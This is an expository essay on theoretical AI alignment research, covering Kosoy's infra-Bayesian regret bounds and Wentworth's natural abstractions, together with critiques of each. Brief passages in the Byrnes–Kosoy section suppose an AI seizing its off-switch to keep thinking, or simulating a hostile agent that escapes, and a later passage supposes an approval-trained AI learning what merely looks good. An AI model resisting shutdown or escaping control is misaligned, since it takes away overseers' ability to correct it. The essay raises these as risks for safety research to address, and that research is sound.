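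Kosoy explained the connection to safety in a discussion of her paper *Ambiguous Online Learning*. Developers need to know that an AI will infer the intended goal from its training data, so they need a guarantee about how it generalizes. A definition of a person's values probably needs one too, since it may have to identify the goals that the person is good at achieving across many situations. Researchers have no sufficiently strong guarantees for efficient algorithms, and Kosoy thinks what's missing is compositionality, which means building a model one part at a time. As a first attempt at this, the paper studies learners that may give several answers at once. Her attempts to turn this into efficient algorithms "haven't produced much so far", and she has become more optimistic about other approaches.

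Researchers outside alignment have had a similar idea. *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) argues that deep networks work because most real tasks break down into small steps, each depending on only a few pieces of information. It also argues that every efficiently computable problem has this structure. If so, the structure can't fully explain why deep networks work, because, as Kosoy pointed out to Petillo, a network sometimes provably cannot learn to imitate another network in any feasible amount of time, even though the second network is easy to run. A theory would have to specify which kinds of composition make learning feasible and show that real data have them. Until then, the relevance of Kosoy's program to today's networks is a conjecture.

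### Safety criteria or algorithms first

Steven Byrnes contrasts Kosoy's "desiderata-first" approach with the more common "algorithms-first" one. Algorithms-first researchers, including Byrnes, start with a kind of algorithm that might lead to AGI, such as a deep network or the brain's learning algorithms, and look for ways to make it safe. Kosoy first looks for precise criteria that would make any system safe, then for algorithms that provably meet them.

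One of her criteria, the Hippocratic principle, is that an AI should not make things worse, by the user's own beliefs, than if the user carried on alone. Suppose the user has at most a 1% chance of causing a disaster in the next hour. The AI predicts what the user might do, draws five courses of action from that prediction, and follows the one it expects the user to be happiest with later. If its predictions are accurate, the chance that any of the five is disastrous is at most $1 - 0.99^5$, or about 4.9%, even if the AI badly misjudges which one is best. The AI takes over only when the expected improvement outweighs the added risk.

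Byrnes doubts that such proofs can rule out strange failures with as little discussion of them as Kosoy expects. For example, an AI that seized control of its off-switch would score badly on a well-chosen objective, so a regret bound seems to rule this out without any mention of off-switches in the proof. This seems too easy to Byrnes. Kosoy answers that cryptographic proofs also cover attacks without listing them, and that finding such a proof takes a great deal of work.

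More specifically, Byrnes argues that to invent new concepts, an AI must learn which thoughts are worth pursuing, set itself subgoals and plan its own thinking. He worries that such a system might seize its off-switch just to keep thinking, in which case nobody could prove a regret bound without first dealing with that danger. Kosoy agrees that AI needs this ability, but doesn't think the need for it invalidates her approach. She is trying to formalize it with metacognitive agents, which choose programs to run and learn from the results. She has noted that if such an agent were certain its computations had no side effects, it might simulate a hostile agent that then escaped. That supports Byrnes's view that the strange failures will have to appear somewhere in the proof, at least among its assumptions. Byrnes holds his view with low confidence and thinks she should continue her work.

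### Does engineering need proofs?

Engineers in most fields rely on tests, experience and safety margins, and seldom prove that a whole machine will work. Petillo raised a version of this point with Kosoy, asking why the method should change when AI companies were making impressive progress by experiment. Kosoy accepted that trial and error would probably fix problems such as jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions, well enough for a commercial product. But she argued that trial and error works only if people survive the errors, and that no one could try again after an error that killed everyone.

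Kosoy also argued that alignment is unusually well suited to mathematics. Algorithms are mathematical objects, so people can study them without waiting for data, and she thinks existing knowledge of physics and other sciences may supply the remaining facts. This is a good reply to the claim that theory must wait for experiments, but it gives weaker support to the claim that proofs will settle how a particular network behaves. A network's behaviour depends on its training data and the situations it encounters, and Kosoy agrees that assumptions about the real world need empirical support. Her climate example also favours a broader kind of theory than proof, since climate scientists rely on well-tested physics, simulations and error bars, all developed with the help of measurements.

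Kosoy wants theorists and experimenters to work closely together. She told Petillo in 2023 that researchers in singular learning theory were much nearer to this than she was, and that she had not yet set up the experimental group she planned.

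## Infra-Bayesian learning, for agents that cannot model their world exactly

A regret bound, the kind of guarantee Kosoy wants from her theory of agents, is a proof that a learner's regret stays below a stated amount in every environment of some class. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, her master's thesis, starts from the simplest setting for such proofs, the multi-armed bandit, which takes its name from slot machines. In each round an agent chooses one of $K$ "arms" and receives a reward. Each arm has a fixed average reward that the agent doesn't know. A standard algorithm takes each arm's average so far, adds a bonus that is larger for arms it has tried less often, and plays the arm with the highest total. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, its expected regret over $T$ rounds satisfies

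$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \le 8\sqrt{K\,T\ln T} + 3K$$

For ten arms, this is at most about 0.09 per round over a million rounds and 0.011 per round over a hundred million. The $\sqrt{T}$ is the important part because it means that the average regret per round approaches zero as $T$ grows. If regret grew in proportion to $T$, the agent would keep making the same mistakes.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

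That bound depends on each arm's average staying fixed. Bayesian guarantees usually depend on a "grain of truth", meaning that the prior gives the true environment some probability, however small. When this condition holds, the learner's predictions about what it will see under its own policy eventually match what happens.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) shows what can happen without it. Suppose a learner assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and considers every bias equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, it gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$. If the flips in fact alternate between heads and tails, the prediction settles at one half, which is the correct frequency, but the learner misses the pattern. If the runs double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), the prediction never settles. After the run of 16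 heads, the learner gives heads a 67% chance. The next 32 flips are all tails, and by the end of them it gives heads a 34% chance. A learner that always bet on the side it considered likelier would keep losing about a third of its bets, so its regret would grow in proportion to $T$.

A learning problem is nonrealizable if none of the learner's hypotheses is true. Gelb argues that learning about the real world is always nonrealizable, because an agent can't hold an exact hypothesis about something that takes more computation than the agent itself. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

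The problem two AIXIs pose for each other also arises in much smaller worlds. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes Alice and Bob, who play a known game repeatedly, each assuming that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may not itself belong to the class. If Alice's strategy does belong to it, Bob's may have to be outside it, which would make Alice's assumption about Bob false. Finding a broad, natural class that avoids this remains an open problem.

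A commenter on Gelb's essay doubted that complexity is the real obstacle. In the commenter's example, a learner must decide which of two functions it faces. One gives the size of the largest group of mutually connected points in a network, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks, but the learner can tell them apart by asking about a network of $n$ points that are all connected, for which the first function gives $n$ and the second gives 1. Someone in the same thread accepted the example but called such cases contrived, and thought it very unlikely that anyone could specify a class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. That reply is convincing about the physical world, but the example shows that a learner can sometimes identify a process it could never simulate.

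Learning theorists usually respond to nonrealizability with "agnostic" guarantees, which assume nothing about the environment and ensure only that the agent does nearly as well as the best strategy in a given class. This works for bandits with few arms, but according to Kosoy and Pathak, it usually requires an infeasible amount of data in reinforcement learning. Infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy and Appel's alternative, keeps a class of hypotheses but lets each one describe only part of the world.

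### Sets of probabilities and the worst case

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions where a Bayesian one gives a single distribution. A closed, convex set of this kind is called a credal set. "Convex" means that it includes every mixture of its members, which makes no difference to the worst case, since a mixture can't have a lower expected reward than all of its ingredients. The agent chooses the action with the best worst-case expected value over the set $C$:

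$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[r(a)]$$

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with a probability that the agent knows only to be between 0.4 and 0.6, and arm B gives the same reward with probability 0.45. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over A's range expects 0.5 from A and chooses it. The worst-case rule values A at 0.4 and B at 0.45, so it chooses B. Compared with choosing A, this gains 0.05 per round on average if A's true probability is 0.4 and loses 0.15 if it is 0.6.

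People often reason this way. In the Ellsberg paradox, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 in an unknown mixture. Most people would pay less for a $100 bet on the second urn, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability explains this, because if red has probability $q$, the two bets are worth $100q$ and $100(1-q)$ dollars, which add up to $100 for either urn. If the agent's credal set allows anything from 40% to 60% red, each bet on the second urn is worth $40 in the worst case.

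Tossing a fair coin to choose the colour raises the guaranteed value to $50, because the chance of winning is then $\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q) = \tfrac12$ whatever the urn holds. A Bayesian who thought the colours equally likely would value the coin toss and always betting on red equally, at $50 each. An agent using the worst-case rule prefers the coin toss because its guaranteed value is higher.

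### What an infradistribution adds

A credal set is enough for a single decision. An agent that acts, observes and acts again must also update the set, and if it applies Bayes' rule to each distribution, it may abandon the plan it judged best at the start. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins $1. If not, the agent is told so and bets on red or black, winning $1 if it is right.

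Before the draw, a plan to bet on black has a 2/3 chance of winning whatever the mixture, because it wins if the ball is black or yellow. A plan to bet on red guarantees only a 1/3 chance, since there might be no yellow balls, so the agent should plan to bet on black. But once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, it switches to red, because by Bayes' rule the chance of red is now at least 1/3 and the chance of black could be zero.

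An infradistribution prevents this by attaching a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$ to each distribution $\mu$, so that each member of the set values a reward function $f$ at

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$$

When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent restricts $\mu$ to those still possible and adds to $b$ the reward it would have received in the others. In the urn example, let $k$ be the share of black balls, anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The offset is $2/3-k$, the expected prize from yellow. Betting on red is now worth $1/3 + (2/3-k)$, which could be as low as 1/3. Betting on black is worth $k + (2/3-k) = 2/3$, so the agent sticks to its plan and bets on black.

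*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent to use this update. The update also includes a rescaling step, which changes nothing in the urn example. When the set contains only one distribution, the update reduces to Bayes' rule, and in the paper's tests such an agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one.

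### What the agent learns

In a robust bandit, each hypothesis $h$ assigns a credal set $h(x)$ to every arm $x$. In each round the environment may use any distribution from the set, and its choice may depend on everything the agent has done so far. The value that a hypothesis guarantees is

$$V_h = \max_x \min_{P \in h(x)} \mathbb{E}_P[r]$$

and regret compares the agent's total reward with the value guaranteed by the true hypothesis $h^*$:

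$$R_T = T\,V_{h^*} - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

So the agent doesn't have to learn everything about its environment. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, its average reward in the long run is at least what the true partial description guarantees. In the example with arms A and B, the guaranteed value is 0.45, and an agent that always plays B has no regret even if A yields 0.6 throughout.

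More than one hypothesis can be true at once. Suppose the class also includes the hypothesis that A always yields 0.6, and this is true. A learner with low regret for every hypothesis must then earn about 0.6. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) state the general point that such a learner does at least about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. They deliberately use this modest standard because, in some robust environments, regret relative to the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

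### The theorems

In her thesis, Kosoy proved a regret bound for "linear" imprecise bandits. In one of her examples, a city sets its traffic lights each day. The average total number of trips from one neighbourhood to the beach and the cinema is fixed but unknown, while the split between them varies with the weather, the films and the lights themselves. An ordinary bandit algorithm would need a fixed distribution of traffic for each setting of the lights. Kosoy's algorithm only has to learn the total, and its regret relative to the best setting under the worst possible split grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ days.

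The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that still fit the data and picks the one that guarantees the highest value. It plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome lets it narrow the set substantially, then picks again. If the hypothesis was too optimistic, the outcomes eventually rule it out. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with $T$, the bound is

$$\frac{R}{S}\,Z^2\,W^{5/6}\sqrt{T}$$

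Here $Z$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses, and $W$ is the number of constraints each one places on the average outcome. $S$ is small if those constraints barely touch the edge of the set of possible outcomes, and $R$ measures how badly scaled the problem is. The proof requires each hypothesis to constrain only average outcomes, and only through equations. Inequalities can be much harder to learn. One family of problems has $D$-dimensional arms and constraints that come ever closer to inequalities. In that family, regret must grow about as fast as $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, or $T^{0.9}$ for $D=21$. The restriction to equations is serious because much partial knowledge is an inequality, such as a minimum payoff. When there are only a few arms, existing algorithms for adversarial bandits avoid this restriction.

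Appel and Kosoy reduced the $Z^2$ in this bound to $Z$ and gave a general test of which problems are learnable. The test depends on how much reward an agent could still be losing when the remaining hypotheses all fit its predictions to within some small error $\varepsilon$. If this possible loss shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$, and the agent can predict accurately enough, then some algorithm keeps regret below $T$ raised to a power less than 1. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm does.

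The predictions come from a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the odds stayed bad, a true hypothesis would keep profiting until it held more than the total wealth, which is impossible, so the odds can't stay bad for long. Another bettor profits whenever the predicted reward is too high, which keeps the predictions from staying too optimistic.

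They also proved a bound for reinforcement learning with finitely many states, where the credal sets describe what might happen next. With episodes of $H$ steps, $S$ states (a different $S$ from the one above), $A$ actions and $T$ episodes, regret is at most about $\sqrt{H^2S^3AT}$, again ignoring logarithms. For 10 steps, 100 states and 5 actions, that formula falls below 0.1 per episode only after 50 billion episodes, even though the total reward in an episode is at most about 1. The result doesn't solve the problem of traps, because the environment resets after each episode and so no mistake is permanent.

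None of these results came with a fast algorithm. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak supplied one that runs in polynomial time for a special case in which the possible arms and the possible outcomes each fill a ball, reward is linear, and the constraints are equations that stay away from the ball's edge. Their own learner had regret that grew as $T^{2/3}$, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved this to roughly $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million rounds, this reduces regret from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

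They also proved that small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so almost certainly no algorithm solves every case quickly. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all the ways to assign probabilities to a list of possible outcomes (a triangle, if there are three). So the hard cases include the ordinary task of predicting which of many things will happen. In most of the hard cases, even an agent that knew the true hypothesis could not quickly find the best arm. In another, such an agent could find it easily, but learning is still hard.

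*Ambiguous Online Learning* applies partial hypotheses to prediction without rewards. Suppose a program is compressing a file in an unknown computer language. In Python, "2==" can be followed by "3" or "x" but not by "#". The learner predicts a set of possible next symbols. It makes an overconfidence mistake if the actual symbol is missing from the set, and an underconfidence mistake if the set includes a symbol that the true syntax forbids. Kosoy proved that for any class of hypotheses, the lowest achievable number of mistakes over $T$ predictions either stays below a constant, grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, or grows in proportion to $T$. With 1,024 ordinary hypotheses, one of which is true, a learner need make no more than 10 mistakes, but with some classes of 1,024 ambiguous hypotheses, it can be forced to make 1,023.

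### Predictors and other agents

Credal sets also give an agent a way to deal with someone who can predict it. In Gelb's example, a skilled predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega asks one of them, and the agent may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. A Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice of question is independent of the agent's answers expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega picks a question that the agent will get wrong whenever there is one. The agent would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so it loses 47.5 cents on average. An infra-Bayesian agent whose credal set includes every way Omega might choose finds that any bet has a negative expected value in the worst case, so it declines. A Bayesian who suspected Omega's method could decline too, but the infra-Bayesian doesn't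 need to model how Omega chooses.

Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor forecasts the agent's choice before the agent makes it. A transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 only if the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, taking only the opaque box earns $10\alpha$ on average, and taking both earns $11-10\alpha$. Taking only the opaque box is better when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.55, and the agent chose correctly both above and below that threshold. But it had been told the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the test didn't require learning or caution about unknown probabilities. The agent succeeded because it evaluates whole policies and lets the environment depend on the policy.

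The offsets in an infradistribution serve a similar purpose over time, since they keep an agent to the plan it would have chosen in advance. This is the idea behind updateless decision theory, and Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, wrote that their framework leads naturally to an implementation of it. (Diffractor is Appel's name on the forum.)

### Caution and the choice of hypotheses

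An agent that plans for the worst may waste good opportunities. Aryal and colleagues measured this using a bandit problem with two arms, which pay 1 with probability 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to whether its world was risky.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
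|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disasters that befell a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times that of a Bayesian with the right prior, because it kept choosing the worse arm. The experiment also favors the worst-case rule. The regret figures imply that the higher-reward arm gains 0.4 per round in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so a Bayesian who knew which arm it was would avoid it if it gave risky worlds a probability just over 4%. The Bayesian with the wrong prior failed because it was almost certain that the world was safe, and a moderately doubtful prior would have prevented most of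 that failure.

A richer set of hypotheses can reduce excessive caution, as with the hypothesis that A always yields 0.6. But someone has to supply that hypothesis, and the theorems are little help in choosing it. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true but guarantees only the worst outcome. A narrower one guarantees more but may be false, and if every hypothesis in the class is false, the regret bound no longer holds, just as in the Bayesian case. Infra-Bayesianism still needs at least one hypothesis to be true, but this is a weaker assumption than the Bayesian one, because a partial description is much easier to get right than a complete one.

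### The distance to neural networks

The closest formal link to neural networks is through the predictions in Appel and Kosoy's algorithm. Their main theorem accepts predictions from any source. Let $\beta$ be a limit on the total prediction error over $T$ rounds, $\alpha$ a limit on the total amount by which the predictions overestimate reward, and $\delta$ the chance that either limit fails. Then

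$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \le 2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon + \alpha + 2T\delta, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta/T}$$

where $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ is the quantity from their test of learnability. A neural network could in principle supply the predictions. But someone would have to prove that its errors stay within $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for every true hypothesis in the class, every environment that fits it and every way the agent might act. Good average performance on test data would not be enough, because the environment may respond to the agent. None of these papers proves such limits for a network trained by gradient descent. The algorithm must also solve a large optimization problem over actions and hypotheses in every round, and no one has shown how to do that quickly for hypotheses as rich as a network's.

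The theorems are even less useful for studying networks that already exist. They provide no way to find a credal set inside a language model, or to check whether its training gave it low regret in the worst-case sense. Aryal and colleagues' agent stores its beliefs as short lists of numbers and chooses among a few actions in tasks with no changing state. They list as open problems larger hypothesis classes, continuous states, and function approximation, which would include the use of neural networks.

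## Natural abstractions: whether different minds form the same concepts

Unlike infra-Bayesianism, John Wentworth's natural abstractions program is aimed at finding out what an existing network knows. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly ever about individual atoms, so anyone who wants to give an AI a human goal has to express it in concepts that the AI shares. Wentworth explained why he expects minds to share concepts in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, which announced his 2021 project. The hypothesis combines three claims:

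- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use roughly the same summaries.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.

A box of gas illustrates abstractability. If the gas particles collide without losing energy, any small error in their estimated positions grows with each collision, until the starting positions are useless for prediction. The number of particles, the volume of the box and the total energy stay the same, so they remain useful. Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at MIRI, pointed out that even a superintelligence would need the concept of energy, or an equivalent one, to predict one particle's speed much later, unless it could simulate the whole box exactly.

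Two minds could keep the same information and still form different concepts. A spinning gear has a rotation speed $\omega$ and a temperature $T$, and both matter at a distance. A mind that tracked $\omega T$ and $\omega^2 T$ would have exactly the same information, but in a form that people would find bizarre. In a long 2023 critique of the program, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner therefore separated the claim that minds keep the same information from the claim that they divide it into the same, roughly discrete, set of concepts.

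Wentworth planned to simulate a realistic system in detail, calculate which information survives at a distance, and check whether the resulting summary was short and whether people recognized it. He would then train networks on the simulation and look for the same summaries inside them. He eventually wanted to build an "abstraction thermometer", a tool that could list the concepts in any environment, and for that he needed an exact definition of what it should detect.

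### Natural latents

A latent variable is a part of a model that helps explain the observed data but is not itself observed, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent variable natural if it meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy.

Suppose a coin is flipped 1,000 times, and its chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Call the first 500 flips $X_1$ and the last 500 $X_2$. If the first half contains 400 heads, one should expect about 400 in the second half too, so each half carries information about the other. But if one already knows that the coin lands heads 80% of the time, the first half doesn't help predict the second. Mediation means that the halves are independent given the bias. Redundancy means that either half is enough to recover the bias. With 400 heads in 500 flips, the estimate is 0.8 with a standard error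 of $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/500}\approx0.018$, compared with about 0.022 for a fair coin.

In exact form, a latent $\Lambda$ is natural over $X_1$ and $X_2$ if

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. The approximate version allows a small error in each condition:

$$I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_i)\le\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

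Here $I$ is the information the halves still share once $\Lambda$ is known, and $H$ is the average number of bits needed to specify $\Lambda$ after seeing one half. The coin's bias is only approximately natural, because it has to be rounded. Nobody can read its tenth decimal place from 500 flips. Coarse rounding makes the bias easier to recover from either half, but the halves then still share some information that the rounded number does not explain.

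The grouping into halves matters because the bias is not redundant over individual flips, each of which gives very little information about it. Wentworth and Lorell recommend lumping many small observations into a few large ones for this reason, and because their error bounds get worse as the number of observations grows.

An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity always has the same value in both parts of a system and the parts are otherwise independent. Many systems don't meet this condition. Suppose two weather stations each report rain on half of all days and agree on 90% of days. Only a constant could always be worked out from either station's report alone, and it would explain none of the 0.53 bits of information that the reports share. Using the first station's report as the latent satisfies mediation exactly, but someone who saw only the second station's report would still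 lack 0.47 bits of information about the first.

### The translation theorem

Suppose Alice is a person and Bob is an AI. Each has a model of the same two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each uses a latent that makes the observables independent. Bob's latent could be completely unlike Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural.

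If Alice can recover her latent from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone, it is information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share. Since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once Bob's latent is known, his latent must contain everything they share, so it determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because $X_2$ is independent of $X_1$ once $X_1$ is known, or he could use $X_2$. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to recover it from either observable alone, which is redundancy. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

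With approximate conditions, if $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation and $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy, then

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for two batches of 1,000 flips. $\Lambda$ is the bias and $\Lambda'$ is the median of a batch, that is, whether heads or tails came up more often. The batches nearly always have the same median unless the coin is close to fair, so seeing one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's median. By the theorem, the bias then determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The median does not determine the bias, however. The two batches share nearly 4 bits of information and the median accounts for at most one of them, so the median satisfies redundancy but not mediation.

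The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the observables. If Bob has noticed that the person flipping the coin can influence the result, his predictions differ from Alice's, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. They can disagree about other things, so an AI could know much more chemistry than Alice and still share her concept of a cup. But an AI that predicts cups better than she does, perhaps because it notices hairline cracks, doesn't meet the assumption. The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes identical predictions, which is awkward for a theory about minds that might surpass people's.

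Other people have looked for a mathematical account of concepts. Arb Research's entry on *Natural abstractions* includes Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* and a post about it by Abram Demski.

### From a shared concept to an aligned AI

Suppose people's concept of a diamond is a natural latent over parts of the world that an AI also models, and the theorem's other assumptions hold. Then the AI's own variables determine whether something is a diamond. A researcher could use mediation and redundancy as guides to finding the concept inside the network. If the network also contains a general search process, which takes a goal and finds plans for achieving it, the researcher could replace its current goal with the diamond concept. Wentworth calls this "retargeting the search".

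Besides a shared concept, this plan requires the network to have a search process with a goal that someone can detach, and nobody has found such a process in a language model. The concept must also be a "true name" in Wentworth's sense, not just a good proxy. Even if the rest of the plan failed, shared concepts would make it much easier to understand what a network is computing.

### Hard cases

Some natural latents are uninteresting. If Alice paints a random pattern of green lines and Bob copies it, the pattern is a natural latent over the two paintings, though it is hardly a concept. Wentworth and Lorell accept this, and hope to use natural latents as building blocks for richer structures that correspond to everyday concepts. One reader defended the definition, arguing that the choice of paintings is what makes the example odd. If Alice's lines started an art movement popular with business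 owners, anyone who saw them on a wall would learn something about the person who lived there. A theory of concepts therefore also has to specify which parts of the world are worth considering together.

The opposite difficulty is that many ordinary concepts don't seem to be redundant. You can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog, and you usually can't tell from a small group of atoms either, unless it includes some DNA. The number three is harder still. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water are on the floor, examining any one of them won't show that there are three objects.

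Wentworth has been looking for a weaker condition, such as being able to recognize the dog from most random samples of 2% of its atoms. The obvious version fails because codes can hide information in combinations of variables. Suppose $A$ is a random bit, and $B$ equals $A$ if a message is "yes" and differs from $A$ if it is "no". Neither bit alone gives any information about the message, but together they determine it. More elaborate codes can make the message recoverable from any 2% of the variables while no single variable reveals anything. These codes need individual variables to hold enormous amounts of information, so Wentworth hoped that limiting the size of the variables would rule them out.

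Human values may be the hardest case. "Good" might be a natural concept, but so might "looks good to people but isn't". An AI trained to win human approval would have a use for both, so someone searching its network for the concept of goodness could easily find a mixture of the two. Soares expected that any definition loose enough to include windows would admit many natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and objectives would determine which ones it used. The hypothesis is more plausible for the things people have values about, such as trees and other people, than for the values themselves. Two people with the same concepts of freedom and safety can disagree about how much of one to give up for the other, and no short summary of the physical world determines which of them an AI should follow.

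### The critiques of 2023

Chan, Lang and Jenner agreed that abstraction was an important subject and wrote out full proofs of two of Wentworth's earlier theorems, but they disagreed with him about how much the theorems showed.

The early results described what happens in an infinite limit, such as which information survives at an unlimited distance. They could miss information that matters only nearby, such as the speed of a gear. Soares raised the same objection to a theorem that required infinitely many variables, since real sets of objects, such as windows, are finite. He also constructed an example in which the infinite case was no guide even to large finite ones. Wentworth accepted the criticism and later said that the finite case had been harder than he expected. The 2025 theorem largely answers the objection, because it concerns two ordinary observables and gives the size of the errors.

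Soares also examined a result that Wentworth had hoped would explain why the world has short summaries. Roughly, if a small summary captures everything in a large body of data that is relevant to some underlying facts, then the data must follow a probability distribution with a simple form. Soares pointed out that the theorem assumes the small summary exists, which is what it was meant to explain. Wentworth agreed that he had confused the underlying facts with the summary of the data about them, and that this left a large gap. He also withdrew a statement that abstractability was "basically proven". The 2025 theorem does not fill the gap, because it establishes what follows if a natural latent exists, not how often one does. The case for abstractability still rests mainly on examples from physics and everyday life.

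Another problem is that redundancy depends on how one divides up the system. Suppose two particles are either both near $+1$ or both near $-1$, each with a little random jitter. One can tell which side they are on from either particle's position. But if one instead describes the system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, one can't infer the side from the distance, so the redundancy disappears. Wentworth replied that physics acts locally, which strongly favours dividing the world by place. His critics were not convinced, because physicists routinely use centres of mass. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem avoids the issue by assuming that Alice and Bob agree on the observables, which is reasonable for two halves of a series of coin flips but less obviously so for a person and a network that receives text.

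Chan, Lang and Jenner's objection about encoding seems the most serious for alignment. Information theory ignores how hard it is to compute one variable from another. If an AI stored a human concept scrambled by a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, its variable would determine the human one perfectly, but nobody could read it. Wentworth agreed completely and said encoding was the main thing he was working on. The translation theorem has the same limitation, because it guarantees that a translation exists but not that anyone can find or compute it.

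Soares's broader complaint was that Wentworth claimed more for his theorems than they established. His example was Wentworth's argument that markets are a better model of intelligence than agents with a utility function. A market of Ann and Bob would refuse a deal that cost Ann $1 and gave Bob $3, because Ann would object. It would also refuse a deal that cost Bob $1 and gave Ann $3, because Bob would object. Yet if they accepted both deals, each would gain $2. Soares argued that capable traders would find a way to get this gain, through side payments or a contract signed in advance, and reported that Wentworth seemed to change his mind. This weakens the earlier example of a market with no utility function, which depends on Ann and Bob being unable to pay each other.

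The critics also worried that there had been no major experiments almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. He had run some simple checks on networks that recognize handwritten digits and said he was trying to find the right answers quickly, without stopping to build a defensible case. Machine learning researchers have since run much larger tests of a related idea, though not of natural latents themselves.

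### Do trained networks converge?

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and usually gives similar inputs similar lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argued that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same representation, a statistical model of the reality behind the data. Wentworth and Lorell cite the paper as a reason to think that networks already share many concepts.

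Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures according to the vision model, and for its caption, the ten nearest captions according to the language model. The score is the share of the two lists that match. Better language models had higher scores, but the highest was only about 0.16, or between one and two matches out of ten. In a set of 1,024 pictures, chance alone would give a score of about 0.01, so the agreement is real, but Huh and colleagues left open whether it was strong.

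They suggested that models converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, because larger models are more likely to find the best one, and because training favours simple solutions. They also gave a proof for an idealized world, in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. Certain learners, trained to recognize which observations occur close together, arrive at a representation in which the similarity of $a$ and $b$ is, up to a constant,

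$$K(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the chance that both occur within a short time of each other. Pictures and descriptions then have the same table of similarities. But as *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) notes, the assumption that observations match events one to one already makes the two tables identical. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture.

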